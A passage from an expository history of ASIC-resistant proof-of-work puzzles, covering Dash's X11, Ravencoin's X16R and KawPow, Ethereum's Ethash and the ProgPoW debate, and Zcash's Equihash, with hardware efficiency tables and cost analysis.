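| iBeLink DM384M | 2016 | 380 MH/s | 750 W | 0.5 | 8 |
| PinIdea DR-1 | 2016 | 500 MH/s | 320 W | 1.6 | 23 |
| Baikal Mini Miner | 2016 | 150 MH/s | 40 W | 3.8 | 56 |
| iBeLink DM11G | July 2017 | 10.8 GH/s | 810 W | 13 | 200 |
| iBeLink DM56G | May 2018 | 56 GH/s | 2,100 W | 27 | 400 |

The 2017 figures come from ASIC Miner Value's *iBeLink DM11G (10.8Gh/s)* and the 2018 figures from Miner Compare's *iBeLink DM56G*. Dash's mining documentation now lists a machine that runs at 119 GH/s on 1,566 watts, or 76 MH per joule.

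Graphics cards also improved, perhaps doubling their work per joule between 2015 and 2017, so the specialized machines' energy advantage over the best card in 2017 was probably closer to 100 times than 200. That is more than scrypt's first 28-nanometre machines achieved (about 40) and well short of the 920 that Khazraee and colleagues modelled for Bitcoin. The advantage per dollar of hardware was smaller at first. Compared with a graphics card at $300, the first iBeLink machine, priced at $2,100, did about five times as much work per dollar, and Baikal's $500 machine did nine times as much.

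GPU miners lost their X11 income within months. By one miner's account of the first few weeks, the first iBeLink buyers recovered their $2,100 in 35 days by renting out their machines on the NiceHash marketplace. That is $60 a day, or 16 cents per MH/s. At that rate a 10 MH/s graphics card earned about $1.60 a day. Crypto Mining Blog later listed the same iBeLink model at $5.42 a day on NiceHash, which puts the card at 14 cents a day, less than the 18 cents it used in electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The true fall may have been less than elevenfold, since the starting figure comes from one miner.

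The early ASICs also became unprofitable. ASIC Miner Value estimates that the DM11G earns $17 a year and uses $710 of electricity. A 10 MH/s graphics card would earn less than two cents a year.

Duffield decided not to replace X11. He told ForkLog that ASICs kept the network working better than anything else, and that the remaining problem was centralization, which he hoped to ease by rebalancing rewards. The manufacturers also limited sales per customer to reduce centralization, but people had little trust in them. After iBeLink sold out its second batch, but before buyers had their machines, 80 to 90 miners appeared on NiceHash. *The x11 ASIC Race Has Begun* compared the episode to Butterfly Labs. Under pressure from Dash users, iBeLink moved its shipping date forward by almost a month and a half.

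### What a longer chain adds to the cost

Patterson had predicted this nine months before the first chips appeared. He compared computing eleven hashes to lengthening an assembly line and concluded that X11 had only moved the point at which developing a chip became profitable.

The break-even condition shows why. Let gᵢ be the cost of running function i on a GPU and aᵢ its cost on a custom chip. For a chain of m functions, the chip's advantage is

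A = (g₁ + … + gₘ) / (a₁ + … + aₘ).

This ratio always lies between the smallest and the largest of the individual ratios gᵢ/aᵢ, so a chain cannot resist custom chips better than its most resistant function does alone. All eleven functions in X11 suit custom circuits because each is a fixed sequence of simple operations on a small amount of data. NIST had judged the SHA-3 candidates partly on how well they ran in hardware.

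The chain changes the engineering cost, which we can write as E = F + m × e. F covers the masks and everything else that does not depend on the length of the chain, m is the number of functions in the chain, and e is the cost of designing one hash circuit. Adding functions raises only m × e, and a circuit designed for one chain can be reused in the next.

Baikal's machine is good evidence that each extra function adds little to an ASIC's power use. Altcoin Update (2016) published the maker's specifications for six puzzles, all running on the same hardware at 150 MH/s. X11 took 40 watts, X13 46, X14 47 and X15 48. Going from eleven functions to fifteen therefore raised the power by 20%. If each of the four added functions used as much energy on a GPU as the average of the first eleven, the GPU's energy per attempt rose by 36%, so the longer chain would have increased the ASIC's advantage.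 Baikal could also spread its engineering cost over every coin that used any of the six puzzles.

Dash itself was probably valuable enough to justify designing an X11 chip. Its miners were receiving very roughly 1,000 coins a day in 2016. Baikal's listed price of $500 or 56 coins implies that a coin was worth about $9, so miners received about $3.3 million a year. Suppose a chip cost $1.7 million to design, three times the estimate by Khazraee and colleagues for a Bitcoin chip on an outdated process. With a sixfold advantage in total cost, the chip would have recovered its design cost after replacing about $2 million of GPU mining, equal to a little over seven months of Dash's payments to miners. No single maker could take the whole market, but several entered it anyway.

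Raising E therefore delays ASICs while a coin is small. Once the coin's payments pass the threshold, GPU miners are as badly off as they would be without it, because A is unchanged. *Prospective Hybrid Consensus for Project PAI* (2019), which surveyed puzzles for a new coin, likewise said that X11 raised the cost of research and development, but that ASICs tend to appear anyway where the market offers enough incentive.

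In *ASIC-Resistance of Multi-Hash Proof-of-Work Mechanisms for Blockchain Consensus Protocols*, Hyungmin Cho (2018) experimentally compared the ASIC resistance of several chained puzzles, measured by the performance gap between ASICs and general-purpose hardware. For most of them, the gap was about the same as for puzzles that ASICs already dominated. Cho concluded that chaining was too weak to prevent ASIC mining.

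Specialized hardware can gain an advantage even when a chain includes a memory-intensive function. Lyra2REv2, which several coins used, includes a version of one such function, Lyra2. Têtu, Trudeau and colleagues (2019) built a complete Lyra2REv2 miner on an FPGA and found that it was significantly more energy-efficient than a GPU.

### A new order for every block

Ravencoin launched on 3 January 2018 with X16R, a puzzle meant to fix X11's most obvious weakness, the fixed order of its hash functions. In *X16R: ASIC Resistant by Design*, Ravencoin's developers Tron Black and Joel Weight pointed out that X13, X15 and X17 kept X11's functions in the same order, so a manufacturer only had to extend an existing chip. X16R uses sixteen functions, the fifteen from X15 plus SHA-512, and changes their order for every block.

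The previous block's hash sets the order. Each of its last sixteen hexadecimal digits selects one function, with 0 for BLAKE, 1 for BMW and so on up to f for SHA-512. In the paper's example the digits are 7da00919b8e86287. The chain starts with CubeHash (7), Shabal (d), ECHO (a) and BLAKE twice (0, 0), and ends with SHAvite (8) and CubeHash (7). Digits can repeat, so this chain uses SHAvite three times and leaves out five functions, including Keccak and SHA-512.

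A CPU or GPU handles the new order by calling its routines in a different sequence. A custom chip needs a switching network that can send the output of any hash circuit to any other. *Fast DFX for Multi Hash Algorithms*, an engineering project on X16R-style puzzles, identifies a larger burden, the spare circuits a chip needs for when a hash function repeats.

When sixteen random digits pick the functions, on average about 5.7 of the sixteen functions do not appear, and the most frequent one appears about three times. A chip with one circuit per function has to send every attempt through the busiest circuit about three times, so it runs at about a third of the speed of a chip for a fixed chain. Random order therefore roughly triples the silicon needed per attempt. It adds much less to the electricity bill, because the chip can switch off circuits that the current block does not use.

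A chip also doesn't have to handle every order of the hash functions. According to Park and colleagues, a developer known as Whitefire990 argued in November 2019 that a designer can ignore runs of more than five identical functions. Such a run occurs in about one block in 100,000, and a chip that can't handle it loses only that block. Black and Weight presented reordering only as a deterrent, and acknowledged in their paper that it does not make an ASIC impossible.

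The hardware figures that *Fast DFX for Multi Hash Algorithms* collects are kinder to X16R than this reasoning suggests.

| Hardware on X16R | Process | Hash rate | Power | MH per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | 16 nm | 19 MH/s | 170 W | 0.11 |
| Nvidia RTX 2070 Super | 12 nm | 34 MH/s | 110 W | 0.31 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 8 nm | 64 MH/s | 330 W | 0.19 |
| OW1 (ASIC) | unknown | 250 MH/s | 1,500 W | 0.17 |
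| Xilinx U55N (FPGA) | 16 nm | 22 MH/s | 24 W | 0.91 |

The OW1 did 1.5 times as much work per joule as the GTX 1080 Ti but only about half as much as the RTX 2070 Super. By that measure, X16R kept its first ASIC close to parity with GPUs, which scrypt and X11 had not done.

The FPGA result suggests that a better design could have done much more. The FPGA avoids the switching network by loading one hash circuit at a time, running it on a batch of 67 million candidates, storing the intermediate results in memory and then loading the next circuit. Loading a circuit takes about 30 milliseconds, and hashing a batch takes 160. The estimated efficiency is eight times that of the GTX 1080 Ti, a GPU from the same manufacturing generation. The project built only eight of the functions and extrapolated to sixteen.

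### Ravencoin changes its puzzle twice

Ravencoin's *What is Raven* records a promise to change the puzzle if anyone built an ASIC for it. Ravencoin's hash rate rose quickly during 2019, and The Cryptonomist attributed part of the growth to FPGAs. In mid-July a user named standarderror published an analysis arguing that mining had become centralized, and the mining pool 2Miners (2019) reported that the developers decided on a fork in response. *Ethereum ECCPoW* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Black also said there was some evidence of X16R ASICs. X16R had held for about a year and a half when standarderror's article appeared, a shorter time than X11 had lasted, despite X16R's extra complexity.

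The hard fork took effect on 1 October 2019. The new puzzle, X16Rv2, added the Tiger hash function before each use of Luffa, Keccak and SHA-512. Ordinary miners only had to update their software. According to The Cryptonomist, the network's hash rate fell 70%, from 27 to 8 trillion attempts per second. Crypto Mining Blog reported a drop of about fivefold.

This drop is the strongest evidence that specialized machines had been mining Ravencoin. Some of it may have come from GPU owners who updated late, but 2Miners reported that Ravencoin became one of the most profitable coins for GPUs and that the number of people mining it through the pool at least tripled. The drop doesn't show how much of the missing hash rate came from ASICs and how much from FPGAs, because both stopped working until the FPGAs were reprogrammed and the ASICs replaced.

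FPGA owners needed only a new configuration file to mine X16Rv2. The Cryptonomist expected them back soon, and thought ASICs just announced by Chinese companies could probably run the new puzzle after a firmware update. The fork had shortened W in the break-even condition, the time a chip for the old puzzle had to earn back its cost, but the hash function it added, Tiger, was of the same kind as the others. In May 2020 Ravencoin gave up hash chains and moved to KawPow, which is derived from the ProgPoW proposal for Ethereum and uses a graphics card's memory and much of its circuitry.

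## Ethereum's Ethash and the ProgPoW proposal

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. Its founder, Vitalik Buterin, wanted a mining puzzle that would give custom chips little advantage, and in 2014 he worked through two designs that never went live. The network launched on 30 July 2015 with a third design, Ethash, which limits miners by how fast they can read memory. Custom chips for Ethash went on sale in 2018, but their advantage over graphics cards was far smaller than on Bitcoin, Litecoin or Dash.

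### Dagger and random contracts

Buterin's first design, Dagger, was meant to need a lot of memory to mine but, unlike scrypt, little to check. Each attempt filled 128 MB with pseudo-random data, making each piece by hashing several earlier pieces together. A miner needed all of this data, but someone checking the result could recompute just the few pieces they needed.

Sergio Lerner, who had designed a rival coin called QixCoin, objected within the month. His Bitslog post, *Ethereum “Dagger” PoW function is flawed* (2014), pointed out that Dagger demanded a lot of memory but did nothing to stop a chip from doing the work in parallel. A designer could connect hundreds of hashing circuits to one shared memory, because each circuit needs the memory only briefly, to fetch its inputs. The chip maker would then pay for the 128 MB once and spread the cost over all the circuits. Lerner guessed that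 a single chip could gain a 100-fold speedup this way. By June, Buterin had listed the shared-memory attack as Dagger's weakness in *On Mining* (2014).

The second design would have had miners run contracts picked at random from Ethereum's blockchain instead of relying on memory. Since a contract can contain any computation, a chip able to run all of them would be a general-purpose processor. If someone built a chip with a profitable shortcut, other people could add contracts that it handled badly.

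Buterin dropped the idea because an attacker can add contracts too. The attacker starts a private copy of the chain from the very first block and fills it with contracts for which only the attacker knows a shortcut. Buterin (2014), *Long-Range Attacks*, gives the example of a loop that hashes successive numbers until it reaches a particular result. The attacker knows that the loop ends after exactly one million rounds and can write down the outcome at once, while everyone else has to run it. No general method can detect such contracts without running them, so the attacker could appear to do billions of times more work than the honest miners. Requiring miners to submit a hashed log of every intermediate step would remove the shortcut, but then most of the work would be hashing the log, and specialized hashing chips would regain their advantage. Later designs with random programs, including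 ProgPoW and Monero's RandomX, generate the programs from a random seed, so no user can choose them.

### How Ethash works

Ethash grew out of a combination of Dagger with Hashimoto, an algorithm by Thaddeus Dryja in which miners read random transactions from the blockchain. *Dagger-Hashimoto*, Ethereum's description of this intermediate design, lists two goals: to give specialized hardware as little advantage as possible, and to let a computer with little memory check a block. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash* specifies the final version.

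1. Every 30,000 blocks, or about five days, the software derives a new seed and expands it into a cache, which was 16 MiB at launch. It fills the cache with a chain of Keccak hashes, then scrambles it in three passes with a function that Lerner had designed.
2. The miner expands the cache into a dataset, 1 GiB at launch. Each 64-byte entry combines 256 cache entries chosen pseudo-randomly. Miners call this dataset the DAG.
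3. For each attempt, the miner hashes the block summary and a counter with Keccak, and repeats the result to fill a 128-byte working value.
4. The working value determines a position in the dataset. The miner reads 128 bytes there and folds them into the working value with a multiplication and an exclusive-or. This happens 64 times, and each position depends on the data from the read before.
5. The miner compresses the working value, hashes it once more and compares the result with the target.

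With each new seed, the cache grows by about 128 KiB and the dataset by about 8 MiB. A checker needs only the cache, so it uses no more than a sixty-fourth of the miner's memory. To verify an answer, it rebuilds the 128 dataset entries that the attempt used, which takes about 33,000 cache reads.

Ethash allows any number of attempts to share one copy of the dataset, the kind of sharing that defeated Dagger, and relies instead on the amount of data each attempt must read from memory. Every attempt reads 64 × 128 bytes, or 8 KiB, and the arithmetic between reads is trivial. Park and colleagues attribute Ethash's resistance to specialized hardware to these reads. A custom chip can do the mixing much faster than a CPU, but fetching the data takes about as long on either because it depends on the connection to memory.

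The chain of dependent reads makes a single attempt slow, but a miner can run many attempts at once. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, documentation for a miner that runs on the company's FPGAs, describes doing the first read for a whole batch of attempts, then the second read for all of them, and so on, so the memory is always busy. Mining speed is then limited by bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver. AMD's RX 580, a popular mining card in 2018, made about 30 million attempts per second (30 MH/s). Each attempt reads 8 KiB, so the card read about 246 GB per second, close to its memory's rated bandwidth of 256 GB per second.

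### The first chips, and the last

Bitmain announced the Antminer E3 and began taking orders on 3 April 2018, two years and eight months after Ethereum's launch. It promised customers shipping between 16 and 31 July, according to a message posted on Ethereum's forum (*Received this earlier today. Thoughts?*). notfx's timeline lists the E3 as the first Ethash ASIC. Measured from launch to first ASIC sale, Ethash lasted about five months longer than scrypt or X11 and nine months less than Bitcoin's puzzle, which was not designed to resist ASICs.

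Bitmain's Antminer E3 made 180 MH/s on 800 watts and cost $800. TechPowerUp's *Bitmain Intros Antminer E3 for Ethereum, GPU Prices Could Finally Cool Down* (2018) compared it with the RX 580, a GPU that made 30 MH/s on around 200 watts. By those figures, the E3 did 1.5 times as much work per joule. The ratio rises to 1.6 with Digital Trends' figures for an unmodified RX 580, 25 MH/s and 175 watts, and to 2.3 against a home-built machine with four older cards described in Tom's Hardware's *Bitmain Announces Ethereum ASIC Miner, Shipping Mid-July*. Many miners tuned their cards to use less power, so the ratio for a well-run GPU operation was probably below 1.5.

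The E3 gave 2.6 times as much hash rate per dollar as a graphics-card miner. That comparison uses a price of about $2,500 for a 220 MH/s graphics-card miner, which Buterin heard from Chinese sources, according to Cryptonewz's *Ethereum's ProgPoW Proposal* (2019). Graphics cards were unusually expensive at the time because miners were buying so many.

The last machines sold before mining ended were better. Bitmain's Antminer E9, on sale from July 2022, was rated at 2,400 MH/s and 1,920 watts. SunLune's Jasminer X4, whose chip TechInsights analysed in *SunLune Jasminer X4 Ethereum Miner ASIC Advanced CMOS Essentials*, was rated at 2,500 MH/s and 1,200 watts. The table compares both with Nvidia's RTX 3060 Ti, one of the most efficient cards for Ethash, after the usual tuning.

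| Hardware | On sale | Hash rate | Power | MH per joule | Dollars per MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 580 | 2018 | 30 MH/s | 200 W | 0.15 | 11 (Buterin's 220 MH/s miner) |
| Antminer E3 | 2018 | 180 MH/s | 800 W | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti, tuned | from 2020 | 60 MH/s | 120 W | 0.50 | 6.7 (at list price) |
| Jasminer X4 | from 2021 | 2,500 MH/s | 1,200 W | 2.1 | not compared |
| Antminer E9 | 2022 | 2,400 MH/s | 1,920 W | 1.25 | about 4.2 |

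The energy advantage of custom chips therefore rose from about 1.5 times to 2.5 times for Bitmain's E9 and about 4 times for SunLune's machine, though the E9's advantage per dollar was only about 1.6 times. After seven years, Ethash was still an order of magnitude better than scrypt or X11 at limiting the advantage of custom chips.

The E3 used 0.54 nanojoules for each byte it read and the RX 580 used 0.81, a ratio of 1.5. This is close to the ratio of about 1.7 in Ren and Devadas's energy estimates for moving data alone. But a chip maker can also shorten the connection to memory. *[Glean] What Is Memory-Hard* (2021) describes how the Chinese company Linzhi did this with its E1400 miner. Linzhi split the dataset among 72 units spread over several chips. Each unit holds part of the data and the logic that computes the next address, so the calculation moves to the data and much less has to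 cross a slow external connection.

The growing dataset also limited how long a machine could earn money. By March 2020 it was approaching 4 GB, and Ethereum developers expected both the existing ASICs and 4 GB graphics cards to stop working within the year. This limit lowers W in the break-even condition without a hard fork.

Bitmain entered anyway because Ethereum mining brought in so much money. For 30 MH/s, a graphics card costs about $340 to buy and $88 to run for a year on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the equivalent share of an E3 costs $133 and $58. The graphics card therefore costs 2.2 times as much in total, and a chip recovers its engineering cost once it replaces GPU mining worth 1.8 times that cost. In April 2018 Ethereum miners were collecting very roughly $7 million a day, so even a $6.45 million design needed to displace less than two days' worth of the network's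 mining.

By the same figures, Ethash met a weaker standard that Buterin had set out in 2014. He aimed for what he called "economic ASIC resistance" and did not expect to prevent custom chips. People who already own a computer pay only for electricity, E, while new buyers also pay for hardware, H. If a custom chip's advantage stays below (H + E)/E, the owners of ordinary machines can go on mining at a profit. For the RX 580 the limit is 428/88, or 4.9, and the E3's advantage was only 2.2. An RX 580 owner spent $88 on electricity for the same mining that cost a new E3 buyer $191. People continued to mine Ethereum with graphics cards until mining ended.

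### ProgPoW

The E3 set off a dispute among developers about whether to fork it off the network. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Opposes Fork to Disable Ethereum ASICs* (2018) reports that Buterin opposed a fork three days after the announcement. One of the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, a public series of changes suggested by developers, would have replaced a multiplication constant in Ethash with five new ones, which might have broken chips with the old constant wired in. The proposal stalled, and it might have accomplished little anyway. BitMEX's *New Ethereum Miner Could be a Game Changer* suggested that Bitmain had built a more flexible kind of chip, less efficient than a true ASIC but immune to such changes.

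A group called IfDefElse, whose only public member was Kristy-Leigh Minehan, submitted a more ambitious design, ProgPoW (programmatic proof of work), on 2 May 2018. *EIP-1057*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposal that specifies it, notes that an Ethash miner uses only a small part of a graphics card, so a custom chip can leave out nearly everything except the memory connection. ProgPoW tries to use the rest of the card as well.

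It keeps Ethash's dataset and its 64 rounds, with four main additions:

- Each read is 256 bytes instead of 128, so an attempt moves 16 KiB.
- The working value grows from 128 bytes to 2 KiB, arranged as 16 parallel lanes of 32 registers, which matches how a GPU processes data.
- In every round, each lane makes 11 random reads from a 16 KiB cache and performs 18 random operations. The operations come from a list of eleven that GPU programming languages already support, such as adding, multiplying, rotating bits and counting leading zeros.
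- The sequence of operations and registers changes every ten blocks, or about every two minutes. The miner's CPU writes and compiles the new program, and the graphics card runs it.

The short interval matters because Ethash's five-day cycle would give some miners time to hand-optimize each program. The proposal also changes which lane reads which part of the data each round, to stop miners from splitting the dataset across a group of chips, as Linzhi does.

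A custom chip for ProgPoW would still be possible. Its designers estimated that such a chip could drop a GPU's graphics pipeline and floating-point circuits, add a few tailored instructions, and gain 1.1 to 1.2 times over the GPU. No one has checked that figure against a real chip. The designers also estimated a potential gain of 2 times for Ethash, close to what the machines achieved, and 50 times for CryptoNight, Monero's puzzle at the time. Their estimates for other algorithms are cruder. They gave scrypt and X11 a potential gain of 1,000 times, but the early machines gained about 40 times on scrypt and 100 times on X11.

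A commenter in the forum thread *ProgPoW Audit Delay Issue* questioned the whole approach. Ethash is nearly all memory traffic, and ProgPoW adds a lot of computation, which takes more silicon and power. The effect on the economics over a mining machine's life is hard to predict. The added computation uses more of the GPU's circuits, but it also makes arithmetic a larger share of the cost, and custom chips usually gain the most on arithmetic.

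### The audits

Ethereum's developers tentatively accepted ProgPoW on 4 January 2019, after Hudson Jameson, who ran their meetings, asked for objections and heard none. In February they decided to commission an audit, which became two. Trouble raising the money delayed the results until September. *ProgPoW The Ethereum Community Speaks* (Jameson, 2020) gives the history.

The security firm Least Authority audited the software, and Bob Rao, a former Intel Fellow, the hardware claims. Both concluded that ProgPoW was a significant improvement on Ethash. According to the audits, ProgPoW would remove the existing ASICs, but as hardware advanced, GPUs might eventually be unable to compete with a custom chip made for ProgPoW.

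Least Authority's main concern was the designers' modified version of Keccak, which Jameson did not consider a problem. Both audits also described a "light evaluation" attack that works on Ethash and ProgPoW. A chip could store only the small cache and rebuild dataset entries as it needs them, as a checker does. By early 2020 the cache was about 56 MiB, small enough to fit on a large modern chip. Rebuilding one 64-byte entry takes 256 cache reads of 64 bytes each, so an Ethash attempt would read about 2 MiB of on-chip memory instead of 8 KiB of external memory. The chip therefore saves energy only if reading a byte on the chip takes less than 1/256 as much energy as reading one from external memory. Least Authority recommended doubling the number of cache reads per entry to 512. The designers declined because they thought the attack was years away and preferred to deploy the code that the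 auditors had reviewed.

After the audits, a developer known as kik found another weakness. In *ASIC friendly computation method of ProgPoW*, kik noticed that the memory-intensive loop could run just once, on an ordinary CPU, because it depends on a seed of only 64 bits. An attacker can fix a seed, run the loop, and then search for a block header and counter that lead to that seed and also give a winning result. The search consists only of Keccak hashes, which need no memory and suit a custom chip. It takes around 2^64 hashes, so the method becomes more attractive as mining gets harder and honest miners need more attempts. kik thought Ethereum's difficulty, above 2^50, was already high enough to make this worthwhile.

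The designers replied that the attack needs modified block headers that other computers on the network would reject, and that the search would take too long to finish before the next block. Completing 2^64 hashes in about 12 seconds requires a rate of 1.5 billion billion a second, comparable to thousands of modern Bitcoin machines working together. That is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but less of one for a company that makes mining chips. Changing the input of the last hash was a simple fix, but the designers again recommended against it.

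### Why Ethereum never adopted it

Two polls made ProgPoW look popular for a while, but neither was strong evidence of support. In an early 2019 poll, holders of 2.9 million ether voted for it and holders of 185,000 voted against. Miners could vote by marking the blocks they found. Those with about 77% of the hash rate took part, and all of them voted yes. But few coin holders vote, and as Jameson noted, owners of ASICs would have been foolish to reveal their share of the network, which the designers thought might be as high as 40%.

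Critics questioned whether ProgPoW was needed as well as how it was designed. If the best ASICs were only two to four times better than GPUs, as Cryptonewz's article said, there was not much of a problem to solve. Phil Daian, a researcher who opposed anti-ASIC forks, argued that resisting ASICs makes a coin cheaper to attack, because attackers can rent graphics cards or buy and resell them, while a change of puzzle would make their ASICs worthless. ProgPoW's supporters answered that the NiceHash rental market could supply only about 3% of the computing power needed to attack Ethereum.

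Supporters also argued that GPUs keep mining open to individuals, but the price of electricity matters more here than the chip. At the efficiencies given above, a miner paying 13 cents per kilowatt-hour spends 1.4 cents a day per MH/s on an E3, while one paying 1 cent spends 0.16 cents on an RX 580, almost nine times less. ProgPoW would not change this difference in electricity prices, even if it removed the E3's 1.5-fold advantage in energy efficiency.

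Some opponents distrusted ProgPoW's mostly anonymous team and suspected that Nvidia had paid for a design that favoured its own cards. Jameson lists this claim as having no solid evidence, though early versions did run better on Nvidia hardware. Others worried that the network would split in two, or wanted all effort to go into leaving proof of work. Many were angry that developers had made the decision in meetings without them.

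On 21 February 2020 the developers discussed deploying ProgPoW in its own hard fork about a month after the next upgrade. Opponents collected signatures against it within days. On 2 March Jameson wrote that ProgPoW was "dead" and attributed this to community dissent. Ethereum Classic, which had split from Ethereum in 2016, considered the same change in its *ECIP 1070* and also rejected it.

### KawPow, the field test

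Ethereum did not adopt ProgPoW, but Ravencoin adopted a variant of it called KawPow. The switch took effect on 6 May 2020, according to Minermore's *Ravencoin Spring 2020 fork FAQ*. The differences from ProgPoW listed in Kryptex's *KawPow* (2026) are in parameters such as how often the dataset changes.

No ASIC for KawPow appears to exist. CoinCalculators' *KawPow Algorithm* (May 2026) states that KawPow is still mined only on GPUs and that "No production ASICs exist". MiningBoard lists 172 machines for KawPow, and in June 2026 it ranked the Nvidia B300, a data-center AI accelerator, as the most profitable, even though the B300 lost $2.33 a day with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A custom miner with a large advantage should have ranked above it. Somebody could still be mining privately with unannounced chips, but KawPow's holding time was at least six years by then, longer than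 that of any earlier puzzle in this history.

The record is less impressive than it sounds, because Ravencoin pays miners so little. MiningBoard's *Ravencoin Mining Hardware* lists a reward of 1,250 coins a minute at about one cent each, or $18,000 a day. With an advantage of 1.2, a custom chip recovers its engineering cost only if it replaces GPU mining worth six times that cost. For the $6.45 million design used earlier, that is $39 million, or almost six years of Ravencoin's total payout, so nobody would build the chip regardless of the puzzle's quality.

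Manufacturers had a stronger incentive to build a KawPow chip during the 2021 boom. Ravencoin's reward was then 5,000 coins a minute and the price hovered around 10 cents for much of the year, so miners earned about $700,000 a day, or $39 million in under two months. Still, no chip appeared. This is evidence that specialized hardware can gain only a small advantage on KawPow, but it isn't conclusive. High prices lasted only about a year, roughly as long as it takes to design and produce a chip, and Ravencoin had already replaced its puzzle twice to get rid of specialized machines, which may have deterred manufacturers.

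### The end of mining

Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake on 15 September 2022, in an upgrade called the Merge. Under proof of stake, people deposit coins for the right to add blocks and can lose the deposit if they cheat. They don't have to solve puzzles, so specialized chips give them no advantage.

The plan to move to proof of stake was older than Ethereum itself, and so older than any Ethash ASIC. *Slasher* (Buterin, 2014) described a proof-of-stake design in January 2014, and that May Buterin wrote that blockchains would probably end up with proof of stake or a mixture of proof of stake and proof of work. The main reasons Ethereum's developers gave for the change apply to mining on any hardware. Proof of stake cut the network's electricity use by more than 99.9%, and it lets the network punish an attacker by destroying their deposit. Concern about who owned the mining hardware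 was part of the wider case against proof of work, but the E3 did not cause the switch, and ProgPoW would not have removed the reasons for it.

Ethereum's plan to switch to proof of stake also affected the incentive to make custom chips. In May 2014 Buterin suggested that Ethereum could launch with a plain SHA-3 puzzle, because manufacturers would see no benefit in making chips for a system that was about to disappear. That would have worked only if manufacturers had believed the deadline. The switch came more than four years after the E3 went on sale, long enough for several generations of machines, and Bitmain was still selling the E9 two months before the Merge. Afterward, owners of graphics cards could sell them to gamers or mine Ravencoin, while owners of Ethash ASICs could mine only Ethereum Classic and a few smaller coins.

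## Zcash's Equihash and the decision to accept custom miners

Litecoin had to use a tiny array because checking a scrypt result takes as much memory as finding it. To avoid this constraint, Biryukov and Khovratovich proposed a puzzle in *Equihash* that takes hundreds of megabytes to solve and almost none to check. Zcash, a currency that can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment, launched with Equihash on 28 October 2016. Custom chips for it went on sale a year and a half later. In June 2018, a panel of Zcash's community voted against making it a priority to block them.

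### Strings that cancel out

Equihash uses a version of the generalized birthday problem. In the ordinary birthday problem, you look for two people in a crowd who share a birthday. In the generalized version, you search a list of random bit strings for a larger group whose exclusive-or (XOR) is all zeros. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

Suppose the list has eight strings of six bits, and we want four that cancel.

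| No. | String | No. | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 1010 | 5 | 11 1100 |
| 2 | 11 0001 | 6 | 00 1011 |
| 3 | 01 0111 | 7 | 10 1110 |
| 4 | 10 0100 | 8 | 00 0010 |

We could test all 70 groups of four. The cryptographer David Wagner published a faster method in 2002.

1. Sort the strings by their first two bits and pair up those that agree: 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 4 with 7, and 6 with 8.
2. XOR each pair. The first two bits cancel, which leaves 1101, 1101, 1010 and 1001.
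3. Look for equal results. Pairs 1–3 and 2–5 both left 1101, so strings 1, 2, 3 and 5 cancel.

The machine needs the whole list for this, because a string's partner could be anywhere in it. Someone checking the answer needs only the numbers 1, 3, 2 and 5. They regenerate those four strings, XOR them and see whether the result is zero.

Equihash has two parameters: n, the length of the strings, and k, which sets the group size at 2^k. Zcash uses n = 200 and k = 9. The miner makes each string by hashing the block summary, a counter and the string's number, and fills a list of 2,097,152 strings. It then sorts and pairs the entries in nine rounds. Each of the first eight rounds clears 20 bits and the last clears 40. The number of strings combined in each entry doubles every round, up to 512. A list yields 1.88 solutions on average. The miner hashes each solution, compares the result with the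 target, and starts a new list with a new counter if none meets it.

A solution consists of 512 numbers of 21 bits, or 1,344 bytes. Checking it takes 512 hashes and a few XORs.

The checker also verifies that the partial results cancelled in the order Wagner's method prescribes. Biryukov and Khovratovich call this requirement "algorithm binding". Without it, a miner with q times the memory could find about q^(k+1) times as many solutions for only q times the work.

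### The penalty for using less memory

Biryukov and Khovratovich's main example uses n = 144 and k = 5. It needs 700 MB and took 15 seconds on one thread of a 2.1 GHz processor. Their headline claim is that a miner with half the memory has to do 1,000 times as much computation. In general, they estimate that cutting memory to 1/q multiplies the work by about

2^k × q^(k/2) × k^(k/2 − 1).

Halving the memory multiplies the computation by about 2,000 for k = 5 and by 25 million for Zcash's k = 9, where the starting point is 522 MB. In theory, a penalty that large should stop anyone from mining Zcash with less memory.

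Programmers cut Equihash's memory use almost at once. The Zcash company offered $30,000 in prizes for faster mining software, and by November 2016 one submission needed only 144 MiB and still found nearly all the solutions. According to the formula, using so little memory should have multiplied the work several hundred million times. The formula assumed that each stored entry carries a list of every string combined into it, up to 256 numbers by the last round. The new programs instead stored two pointers to entries in the previous round and traced them back to recover the list only for the few solutions at the end.

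Alcock and Ren (2017), in *A Note on the Security of Equihash*, disputed the theory as well. They found that nobody had proved a minimum amount of extra computation needed to run Equihash with less memory, and that its security did not rest on Wagner's algorithm as claimed. They saw no immediate threat, but called Equihash a heuristic scheme with no proven guarantees. Equihash used a larger array than Litecoin but lacked a proof like scrypt's, which itself has little bearing on an array as small as Litecoin's.

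### How Zcash chose a small puzzle

Zcash originally planned to use Equihash with n = 144 and k = 5. *An analysis of Zcash's use of the Equihash proof-of-work scheme* (Solar Designer, 2016), a review that the Zcash company commissioned, explains why the company changed these parameters. The company wanted people to mine on whatever they owned, even smartphones. Its early software took about 50 seconds to solve one puzzle, too long for a network that adds a block every two and a half minutes. Switching to n = 200 and k = 9 cut that to 35 seconds, which was enough to get the test network running properly.

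The switch also cut the starting list from 604 MB to 52 MB. Better software soon solved several puzzles a second on each processor core, so the larger setting would have worked after all. Solar Designer had recommended returning to it that September, as had Equihash's designers, but Zcash launched with the smaller setting.

Before launch, the company had said that nobody was likely to build cost-effective custom hardware in the foreseeable future. Solar Designer thought this could be true only if too few people wanted such hardware. A program limited to 128 MiB of memory still found 97% of the solutions, and the largest server processors already had over 64 MiB of SRAM. A 16-nanometre chip might hold up to 512 MiB, and miners could use chips with faulty memory that other buyers would reject. Solar Designer's rough guess was that custom hardware would be 10 to 100 times better in both energy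 efficiency and hardware cost.

Biryukov and Khovratovich had expected memory bandwidth to limit custom mining chips, as it limits Ethash miners. The fastest commercial memory they knew of delivered 512 GB per second, about 30 times as much as ordinary desktop memory. A chip with built-in memory avoids that limit.

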